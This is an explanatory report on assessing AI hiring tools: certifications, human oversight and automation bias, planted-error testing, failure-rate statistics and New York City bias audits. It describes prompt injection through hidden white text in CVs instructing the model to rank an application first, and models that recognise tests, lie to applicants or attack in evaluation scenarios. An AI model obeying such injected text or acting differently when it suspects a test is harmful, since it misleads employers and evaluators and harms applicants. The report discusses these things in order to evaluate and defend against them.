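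No court had found that Workday's software discriminated, so the case does not show that a company with sound controls produced discriminatory outputs. The two assessments can contribute little to the dispute. They came more than two years after Mobley sued, so they cannot establish how Workday ran its AI work when the software handled the applications in his original complaint. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a list of products on Workday's compliance page, including Contract Management and Document Intelligence, and an employer has to check that list for the hiring product it uses. Neither framework requires an assessor to calculate how often the software rejected applicants over 40, Black applicants or disabled applicants compared with everyone else.

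A ruling in Mobley's case would not by itself show whether Schellman was right to certify Workday's management system. The certificate may have been correct when Schellman issued it even if the software discriminated against Mobley, and Workday could win on a point of law or because the plaintiffs could not prove what the software did. To settle the factual dispute, the parties need evidence of how the software treated applicants, which an examination of Workday's governance was never meant to collect.

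## Whether human oversight works

When a hiring tool ranks a good applicant too low, the usual safeguard is a recruiter who reviews the tool's rankings and can disagree with them. This review is a control, so an assessor can check whether it exists, is well designed and took place all year. But a recruiter can open every file and click "approve" on time while missing most of the tool's mistakes, and an assessor who only checked that the reviews took place would find no deviation.

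### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring tools of this kind as high-risk and requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers:

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
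- to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- to interpret its output correctly;
- to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A recruiter might need to know, for example, that the tool handles career gaps badly, that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of doing well in the job, and how to move an applicant up the list. The vendor can build some oversight measures into the product and leave others to the employer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority, so examining the vendor alone cannot establish that oversight works. The paper adds that until late 2027, only contracts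 can settle whether the human check is real.

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but a recruiter who can override the tool may never do so. The article requires oversight to be effective without specifying what share of errors a reviewer has to catch. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that such a threshold is hard to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard measures what applicants care about, but to apply it an assessor has to know what the tool got wrong and what the reviewers did about it.

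### What records can show

An assessor can confirm a good deal about human oversight from documents. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, expects employers to give reviewers training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to challenge decisions, and to log each override with the reason for it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act into questions about hiring tools, including how the system traces overrides and whether reviewers can adjust a ranking outside a few predefined cases. The assessor can check whether reviewers have that ability by logging in with a recruiter's permissions and trying to move an applicant in the ranking.

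Responsibility can remain unclear even when reviewers are named. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them, since each might assume the other had checked.

Records are more useful for detecting bad oversight than for confirming good oversight. If a recruiter confirmed 300 rejections in ten minutes, nobody read the applications. But spending four minutes on each doesn't show whether the recruiter was reading carefully or doing something else. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that assessors check correction rates, reasons, review times and training, and also review individual cases. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight.

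The ICO found a gap of this kind when it spoke to more than 30 employers for a report that, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, came out on 31 March 2026. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes evidence that hiring managers weighed up the high scorers but were unlikely to review the low ones. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every score but only glances at the applicants marked red before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Neither the training record nor the approvals would reveal the problem. An assessor should therefore examine the reviews of low-ranked applicants separately, since the wrongly rejected applicants are in that group.

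### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People may overlook a problem the system did not flag, or act on incorrect advice. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice even when it would have improved their decision.

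*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested both tendencies in hiring and lending. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a loan repayment game, and trained AI models on the results. They then showed 1,411 human resources and banking professionals 12 pairs of applicants each and asked whom they would hire or lend to, paying them more if the applicants they chose had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

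The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the biased AI discriminated against women, even though the researchers had warned that relying on it might lead to discrimination.

The professionals did not simply obey the AI, however. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades differed by two points. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The paper concludes that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI partly to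 suit their own preferences. The biased AI still changed who got hired, although an override log would have shown that people often disagreed with it.

The stakes were a few euros, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a real employer. The researchers also compared patterns of choice without labeling individual recommendations as wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often overseers catch wrong recommendations.

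*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

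Other results look much milder, partly because of the denominator the researchers use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those a pathologist who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. Those 12 cases are only 0.2% of all the diagnoses, but the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 cases, so the pathologists stopped at most 27 of its errors. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so deference was not the main problem. Similarly, a recruiter who undervalues people with career gaps is unlikely to correct a tool that does the same.

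*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a threshold 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Because the sample was small, the paper reports only descriptive statistics.

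People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public. People followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both they rejected correct advice significantly more often. A reviewer can therefore worsen the results of a good tool, which is another reason not to count overrides as successes.

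The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The override log could have the same effect, because a recruiter who has to write a reason for each override, but not for each approval, has an incentive to approve. An employer could ask for a short reason in both cases.

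Human review can also help. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggested candidates and then searched for more themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than lists from the AI alone or from recruiters who skipped its suggestions. The recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the result.

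### What a 2% override rate means

Suppose two employers use the same hiring tool, and recruiters at each review 1,000 of its recommendations and override 20 (2%). The tool makes 20 wrong recommendations at the first employer, where it suits the jobs, and 120 at the second, where it suits them badly.

| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 18 | 15 |
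| Right ones overridden | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong ones that go through | 2 | 105 |

The override rate equals *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers override, and *f* is the share of right ones that they override. The log gives only the overall rate, which many combinations of *e*, *d* and *f* can produce. A recruiter who overrode one recommendation in fifty at random would also have a rate of about 2%. Measuring deference by agreement has the same weakness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a parole experiment, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, but people also agree with advice because it is right.

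An assessor can tell the two employers apart by planting errors. The assessor writes 50 fictitious applications, sets the tool's recommendation on each so that it plainly breaks the employer's own requirements, and mixes them into the recruiters' normal work over several weeks. Some applicants are qualified but marked for rejection, and others lack a compulsory licence but are marked for interview. The assessor also adds fictitious applications with correct recommendations, because a recruiter who overrode every recommendation would catch all 50 errors.

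Suppose the first employer's recruiters catch 45 of the 50 and the second's catch 6. The 95% confidence intervals are about 78% to 97% and about 5% to 24%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The assessor can then estimate how many real errors got through. If experts re-examine the second employer's 20 overrides and find 15 justified, and recruiters catch about 12% of errors, the tool made roughly 15 ÷ 0.12 = 125 errors, of which about 110 went through. This estimate is rough. Given the confidence interval for the catch rate, the tool could have made anywhere from about 60 to 330 errors. Even 60 would be a serious finding for an employer that had taken a 2% override rate as a sign of an accurate tool.

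Other industries already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites both examples and proposes similar tests for the people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies, where it found that nobody had run or published one. The ICO expects employers to keep an override log, but lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information only as an option they may consider.

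### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how these errors compare with real ones. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. A recruiter might likewise notice a false statement in the tool's summary of an application but overlook an omitted qualification. An assessor can reduce the problem by planting mistakes that the tool has made before, including subtle ones, but this leaves out the kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

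Frequent planted errors can also distort the result. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment received wrong advice in 30% of cases, and people who see errors that often may grow suspicious. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) keeps planted errors sparse by spreading them across several copies of each paper, and uses clean copies to measure false alarms. A hiring test with sparse errors would have to be longer to include enough of them.

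The test applications should be fictitious, because reversing the tool's recommendation for a real applicant could deprive that person of a job, but using them still deceives the recruiters. Gaudeul and colleagues used real applicants and working models because experimental economists have a norm against deceiving participants. An employer can warn its recruiters that test cases will appear during the year without saying when, but the warning may make them more careful than usual. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. If recruiters who expect a test catch only 12% of the errors, they probably catch no more on an ordinary day.

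To avoid deception, an assessor can have experts judge a random sample of the recommendations that recruiters approved, without showing the experts the tool's scores. In a sample of 200, they would find about 21 wrong recommendations at the second employer and none or one at the first. This method uses real errors, but it costs more and works only where the experts agree on what a wrong recommendation is. Planted errors avoid that dispute because they break a stated requirement, but they therefore reveal little about a reviewer's judgment in close cases.

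Neither method tests for errors that are visible only across many applications. If the tool places applicants over sixty a few positions lower than equally qualified younger ones, each ranking may look reasonable to the recruiter who reviews it. Gaube and colleagues leave such patterns to a slower layer of oversight, in which people monitor results across many decisions. They need measurements of the tool's performance and a standard for judging those measurements.

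## Whether a system meets performance criteria set in advance

A performance test examines the hiring tool's output rather than how people control and oversee the tool. The assessor runs the tool on a set of cases and compares the results with a *performance criterion*, which consists of a measure, a threshold and a set of conditions, all fixed before the test. Otherwise, the vendor could look at the results and then choose the measure on which its tool did best.

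### From a claim to a conclusion

Suppose the tool uses a language model to write a short summary of each application, and the vendor claims that the summaries are accurate. An assessor can't test this claim until someone decides which errors count. One serious error would be listing a qualification that isn't in the application, because a recruiter who reads only the summary will believe it. The vendor therefore makes a narrower claim, that the tool rarely invents qualifications.

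The *conditions of use* specify the version of the tool, the language model inside it, the instructions the vendor gives that model, and the applications the claim covers, here English-language applications for office jobs. A good result would not show that the tool works on scanned CVs in German. The assessor also has to test the whole tool, because a language model with excellent benchmark scores may still fail inside a product. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives this as a reason public leaderboards are often insufficient.

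The *measure* is the share of summaries that contain at least one invented qualification. Two people compare each summary with the application, following written rules for doubtful cases, such as whether "fluent Spanish" counts as an invented qualification when the applicant wrote "conversational Spanish".

The parties set the *threshold* at 1%. An employer that receives 20,000 applications a year would then tolerate up to 200 summaries with a false qualification. No statistical method can determine whether 200 is acceptable, so the employer has to decide.

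The assessor draws the *test sample* at random from applications that employers recently received, so that common and unusual ones appear in their normal proportions. The vendor's engineers should not see the sample beforehand, because they could adjust the tool to handle those particular applications.

The *conclusion* should depend on the sample's size. Suppose the tool scores 93% in a test of the vendor's other claim, that it ranks at least 90% of cases correctly. A tool that falls just short of 90% in the long run would still get 93 or more right out of 100 random cases about one time in five, but it would get 930 or more right out of 1,000 less than once in 1,000 attempts. A score of 93% therefore supports the claim only weakly with 100 cases, but strongly with 1,000.

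### What a clean test supports

If the assessor checks 299 summaries and finds no invented qualifications, the tool may still invent them occasionally. Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* of them all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small failure rates the solution is close to 3/*n*. With 299 clean cases the limit is just below 1%, which meets the vendor's threshold. With 900 it is about 0.33%. The 95% means that if the tool invented qualifications in 1% of its summaries, 299 summaries in a row would be clean about one time in twenty.

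If the tool invents a qualification in one of 299 summaries, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the test no longer supports "below 1%". A plan that allows one failure needs 473 cases. The assessor has to choose the plan beforehand, because an assessor who keeps adding cases until the tool passes will approve too many bad tools. The 299-case plan, which allows no failures, can also reject a good tool. A tool that invents a qualification in only one summary in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 299.

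The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and come from real use. Running ten applications thirty times each produces 300 summaries, but mostly shows how the tool handles those ten applications. Similarly, 299 applications to one company's graduate scheme may be so similar that they count as far fewer independent cases, and they would show little about how the tool handles an application from a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience.

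Testing becomes impractical when failures have to be very rare. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, such as one in a million demands. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that claim through testing would take three million cases without a failure. The paper cites a typical requirement of less than one failure in a billion for critical computer-controlled systems. Engineers support such claims with a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning.

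They recommend relying less on the AI component and placing simpler systems around it as guards. In the hiring tool, an ordinary program could search the application for each qualification named in the summary and hold the summary back if it found no match. The program would sometimes hold back a correct summary because the applicant had used different words. But an assessor could read the program's code to work out which invented qualifications it would catch, and nobody can analyze the language model that way.

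### Attack tests

Applicants may also try to manipulate the tool, for example by hiding a line of white text in a CV that instructs the language model to rank the application first. This is called prompt injection. If a tester writes 900 such attacks and the tool resists them all, that does not show that attacks succeed less than 0.33% of the time.

The tester picked the 900 attacks by hand, so they are not a random sample. They might all be rewordings of three basic tricks. If a real attacker finds a fourth that works and posts it online, thousands of applicants can copy it. The success rate of real attacks would then depend on how fast the post spread. If 90 of the 900 test attacks succeed, that doesn't mean the tool fails on 10% of ordinary applications, because most applicants never attack it.

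A tester could define a library of known attacks and draw from it at random, and the formula would then give a limit for attacks in that library but not for any others. Attack tests are better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how often they matter. One successful attack proves that the tool has a weakness, which the vendor can fix. If every attack fails, the employer knows that this version resisted these attacks, which is useful, particularly if they include the tricks that applicants currently use.

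### AIUC-1 and KPMG's 900 tests

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text. A hiring agent might email applicants, book interviews and update applicants' records. Schellman warns that one wrong action by an agent can trigger a series of others in connected systems. A test of the hiring agent therefore has to check its emails and bookings as well as the wording of its answers.

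According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The certification has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC, which also sells insurance for AI agents, runs the technical tests, and an auditor it accredits examines the rest. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the auditor's part as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

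The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also check what the certificate covers, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. A vendor of hiring software could certify the agent that books interviews and leave out the one that ranks applicants. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains, so a certified agent may not have been tested for every risk on the list.

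KPMG (2026) announced on 27 August that it had become the first of the Big Four accounting firms to gain the certification, for an agent platform called aIQ Capture. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, which covered hallucinations, interactions in high-risk domains, content safety, prompt injection and other scenarios meant to challenge the agent.

If those 900 tests had been independent random draws from the agent's everyday work, and it had passed them all, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.33%. KPMG's announcement doesn't support that figure, because it omits the number of failures, the pass mark, and how the testers chose the scenarios. Some of the tests were attacks, for which the formula doesn't work. The total also combines several risks. If 100 of the tests concerned hallucinations, for example, the upper limit on the hallucination rate would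 be about 3%, even if those tests were a random sample and the agent passed them all. The certificate may rest on good work, but a customer would have to ask KPMG for the results by category to find out what they support.

In October, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

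The combination addresses a gap, since a SOC 2 examination alone need not test an agent's behaviour. An employer should still weigh the two kinds of evidence separately, because an accountant's opinion that a vendor's controls worked all year does not make up for running only 100 hallucination tests. "Business risk" is also narrower than it may sound, because a tool that wrongly rejects a few hundred people might cost its vendor very little but matter a great deal to those people.

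### Singapore's pilot

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes in detail how outside testers design such tests. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The report covers the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 testing firms. The applications had to be in live use or intended for it. Each tester had to come from outside the organisation and test the application rather than the underlying model or the company's compliance process.

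Each pair chose a risk, a measure, the test data and an evaluator (the person or program that scores the outputs), and these choices varied with the application. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one measure was the share of refused questions that it should have answered. For a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, the testers measured how often a draft contained hallucinations or contradictions, and how similar the drafts were when the tool received the same input twice. For MIND Interview's candidate-screening tool, the risk was unfair bias, and the testers compared results by sex and race.

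Thirteen of the 17 participants named finding suitable test data as a challenge. Public benchmarks rarely fitted a particular application, and many organisations had few historical records, so the testers often wrote synthetic cases or simulated users. These tests can expose failures that a few months of real records would miss. Testers can use them to estimate a failure rate only if they resemble real use, including in how often each kind of case occurs.

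Deciding what to test also took so long that little time remained for testing. Most testers used a few hundred cases. Even if a random sample of that size produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be around 1%, which might be acceptable for a helpdesk but not for a hospital.

Testers would need about 92,000 random prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI gives the figure as approximately 10,000, but that many prompts would catch such a failure at least once only about 63% of the time. The higher figure strengthens Mohiuddin's broader point that testers can't find rare failures by brute force.

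The report also advises testers to check an application's intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital was using one that summarised medical reports and recommended a follow-up schedule for each patient. The testing firm Softserve compared the facts the application had extracted with an expert's version. It then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation they led to. With both results, the hospital could tell whether a bad recommendation came from a misread report or a misapplied guideline. An assessor could separate the hiring tool's errors in the same way, by checking the qualifications it extracted before checking the ranking.

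Fourteen of the testers used a language model as a judge to score outputs, usually because people would have taken too long. A clean result is less informative if the judge misses errors. For example, if the judge detects only half of the invented qualifications, the upper limit on the true failure rate after 299 apparently clean summaries is about 2% instead of 1%. The assessor can estimate how many errors the judge misses by having people check a sample of the same summaries. Leigh Bates of PwC, in another guest article, recommends such checks and warns that a judge from the same family of models as the system under test may be biased, although PwC had not observed this in its own work.

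The pilot produced better evidence about testing methods than about the applications tested. IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results, so readers can learn how Softserve tested the hospital's application but not whether it was good enough. A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and runs tests lasting up to three months, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Participants publish case studies, but the test results stay confidential between the organisation and its tester, as AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains.

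By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The newest case studies include an AI hiring agent from impress.ai and a tool the job site Jobstreet uses to judge how well people match jobs. Singapore also plans to accredit testing firms under a scheme due to launch by the third quarter of 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). In April, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and attack-testing generative AI. A common method would make two testers' results easier to compare, but each employer would still have to decide how many invented qualifications to tolerate.

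### Whether auditors can vouch for outputs

Some auditors doubt that their profession can reach conclusions about AI outputs at all. AI buyers have been told that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around AI but not on its output, in a sentence attributed to the audit firm Linford & Co and dated April 2026. The attribution apparently refers to Linford & Co's article on employees' unapproved use of AI, but that article doesn't contain the sentence. LBMC's *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, by Andrew Stansfield, a cybersecurity manager at the firm, contains almost the same words and is probably the original source.

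According to Stansfield, reasonable assurance requires enough evidence that a statement is complete, accurate and free from material misstatement. Because an AI system's output can vary, Stansfield concludes that an auditor could never be confident that it will meet this standard. The auditor could still confirm that nobody had tampered with the system's prompt, or that staff had reviewed the outputs as the company required.

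Ben Burkett, a partner at Linford, takes a similar position in an article for the firm. An auditor of ordinary software can recalculate a result and compare it with what the software produced. An AI system may not give the same result twice, and even its developers often can't explain how it reached a result. Burkett therefore tells clients that they have to trust the controls around the model.

Variation in a system's outputs is a good reason not to promise that every output is correct, but auditors don't promise that a control worked every time either. An auditor who tests 25 of 140 model changes accepts that a few of the others may lack a signature. People's work also varies, and a manager may review one change carefully and approve the next with little scrutiny. Auditors deal with this by testing a sample from the whole period. If variation alone ruled out reasonable assurance, they could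 not give it on any control that depends on human review.

The same method works for outputs if the claim is about a rate. "The tool invented a qualification in fewer than 1% of its March summaries" is either true or false, even though nobody can predict the next summary. To allow for variation between runs, the assessor can sample from the summaries the tool wrote in March, or rerun it on randomly chosen applications and count each application once. The result will have a margin of error, which is acceptable because reasonable assurance does not require certainty.

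Some outputs cannot be assessed this way. If two applicants are both well qualified and experts disagree about which is better, an assessor has no criterion for deciding whether the tool ranked them correctly. The difficulty would remain even if the tool produced the same ranking every time, so variation in its output is not the cause.

In practice, checking a company's controls already overlaps with checking its system's outputs. Linford & Co advises companies to compare a retrained model's outputs with historical baselines and to set alerts for changes in accuracy or bias. An auditor who examines those controls seriously will have to consider whether the accuracy figures are right. PwC told the Financial Times that it already checks the accuracy of particular clients' chatbots, according to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*. A check for one client is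 a more limited service than an opinion that outsiders can rely on, but the testing could be much the same.

### When the model changes

In the same article, Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, says "we are still quite a way away" from unequivocally giving assurance of an AI model, because models keep learning from new data and their response to the same situation can change. An audit firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured later failed.

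Many deployed language models do not learn continuously in this way. The numbers that determine their behaviour stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. But a product built on such a model can still change often, because the hiring vendor may edit its instructions to the model or the model's supplier may replace it. An agent that keeps notes on past tasks can behave differently without any update. Morgan is right that an old test may not describe the system an employer is using today.

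The assessor can still give assurance about a system that changes by limiting the conclusion to one version, such as version 4.2 of the hiring tool with a named language model and a fixed set of instructions. A financial auditor similarly gives an opinion on last year's accounts even though the company goes on trading. The assessor's conclusion helps an employer only if the vendor shows which version is running. A vendor that rents its language model from another company also needs a contract that lets it keep the same version or requires notice of a change.

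Each new version has to be tested again. A quarterly timetable like AIUC-1's could leave a new model untested for almost three months if the supplier replaced the old one the day after a test, so it would be safer to retest after every significant change. A fresh sample of 299 summaries is large enough to catch a serious deterioration. If an update raised the rate of invented qualifications to 2%, the tool would have about a 0.2% chance of producing 299 summaries without one.

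A tool needs regular retests even when it stays the same, because the cases can change. Burkett imagines a hospital system that begins to classify urgent heart cases as routine after the language in doctors' referral notes shifts. Job applications could shift similarly as more people write them with AI. The assessor should therefore draw each new sample from recent applications, because retesting on the old sample would only show that the tool still handles last year's applicants.

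The assessor might then conclude: "In March, version 4.2 invented qualifications in fewer than 1% of its summaries of English-language applications for office jobs, at 95% confidence." This is well short of the unequivocal assurance Morgan describes, but it is still a conclusion about outputs, and an employer could use it to compare vendors or decide whether recruiters need to check every summary. Some legal risk would remain, since a customer could read the sentence as a guarantee for April and sue when the tool failed. The assessor can reduce that risk by stating the version and dates next to the result rather than in an appendix.

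### When a test measures something else

A test can be large, random and up to date, and still not measure the quality it is named for. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", a common measure of whether an AI system's output matches its source material. Some versions check that the source supports each statement, while others check only that the source doesn't contradict the statement.

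If an application never mentions languages but the summary says the applicant speaks fluent Spanish, the summary fails under the first definition because nothing in the application supports the statement, but passes under the second because nothing contradicts it. Under the second definition, a tool could invent a qualification in every summary and still get a perfect faithfulness score, and testing 30,000 summaries instead of 300 would not reveal the problem.

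A measure can also give the wrong weight to different errors. The foundation describes a standard score for summaries that may treat all the main facts in the source as equally important. A summary of a colonoscopy report could be useless if it left out the number of polyps, however many other facts it included. With equal weighting, a summary of a driver's application that contains nine facts out of ten would score 90% even if the missing fact was the driving licence.

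The assessor can check a measure before relying on it. One method is to score 50 accurate summaries, add an invented qualification to each and score them again. If the scores hardly fall, the measure doesn't detect invented qualifications and the assessor needs a different measure. The foundation recommends that experts in the field review and approve both the definition of a measure and the way testers apply it. In hiring, an experienced recruiter would probably spot the problem with the licence sooner than a statistician.

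### When a model recognises the test

The zero-failure bound also assumes that the system behaves the same in tests as in use. Language models can sometimes detect a test from unrealistic details and may then behave differently.

Suppose a tester puts two versions of a hiring agent through the same invented scenario, in which the agent could fill interview slots faster by lying to applicants. The newer version lies less often, but its output more often mentions that the scenario looks like a test. The lower rate of lying doesn't show whether the newer version is better behaved or held back because it recognised the test.

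A model that thinks a scenario is simulated might look less safe, because it may attack more freely if it assumes that nobody will get hurt. The institute tested this by telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. This suggests that a belief that the target was imaginary does not fully explain the attacks, provided the model believed what it was told.

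The risk is smaller for a test of the hiring tool's summaries. If the assessor draws real applications at random and submits them through the normal system, nothing distinguishes them from the day's other work. Invented applicants and hand-written attacks are easier to recognise as tests. The assessor can count how often the model mentions a test, but the model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

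A better check is to compare the test results with the tool's ordinary work. The assessor randomly samples summaries that the tool had already written for employers and has people check them for invented qualifications. If the tool invented no qualifications in 299 test summaries but did so in 3% of this sample, the employer should rely on the 3% figure.

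## What bias tests measure and what they leave open

The vendor's claim that its hiring tool is fair was too vague to test, but a narrower claim about selection rates can serve as a performance criterion. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that makes employers publish such measurements. The law settles how to calculate them, but not how large a difference between groups is acceptable or whether selection rates are the right thing to compare.

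### The bias audit in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants in the city unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use it and how to request a different selection process, though it doesn't have to grant the request.

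The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool moves forward 48% of men and 47% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor has to calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

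Combinations of sex and race can reveal differences that the separate comparisons miss, but they also produce small groups. In the first worked example in the city's rules, every ratio for sex alone or race alone is at least 0.84, while the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because the group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave it out of the impact ratios if the summary gives the reason and still reports the group's size and selection rate.

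When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This comparison can hide large differences among the top scorers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 75 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

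### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In its published answers to employers' questions, the City of New York says the law does not require employers to act on audit results, even if the results seem to show that a tool puts one group at a disadvantage. In the second worked example in the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could post it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

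An employer that publishes its bias audit results might still break another law. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* discusses the audit alongside an amendment to the state's human rights law. Under the amendment, an employer may have to show that a practice with unequal effects is a business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. A low ratio on the employer's website could therefore help an applicant who sues.

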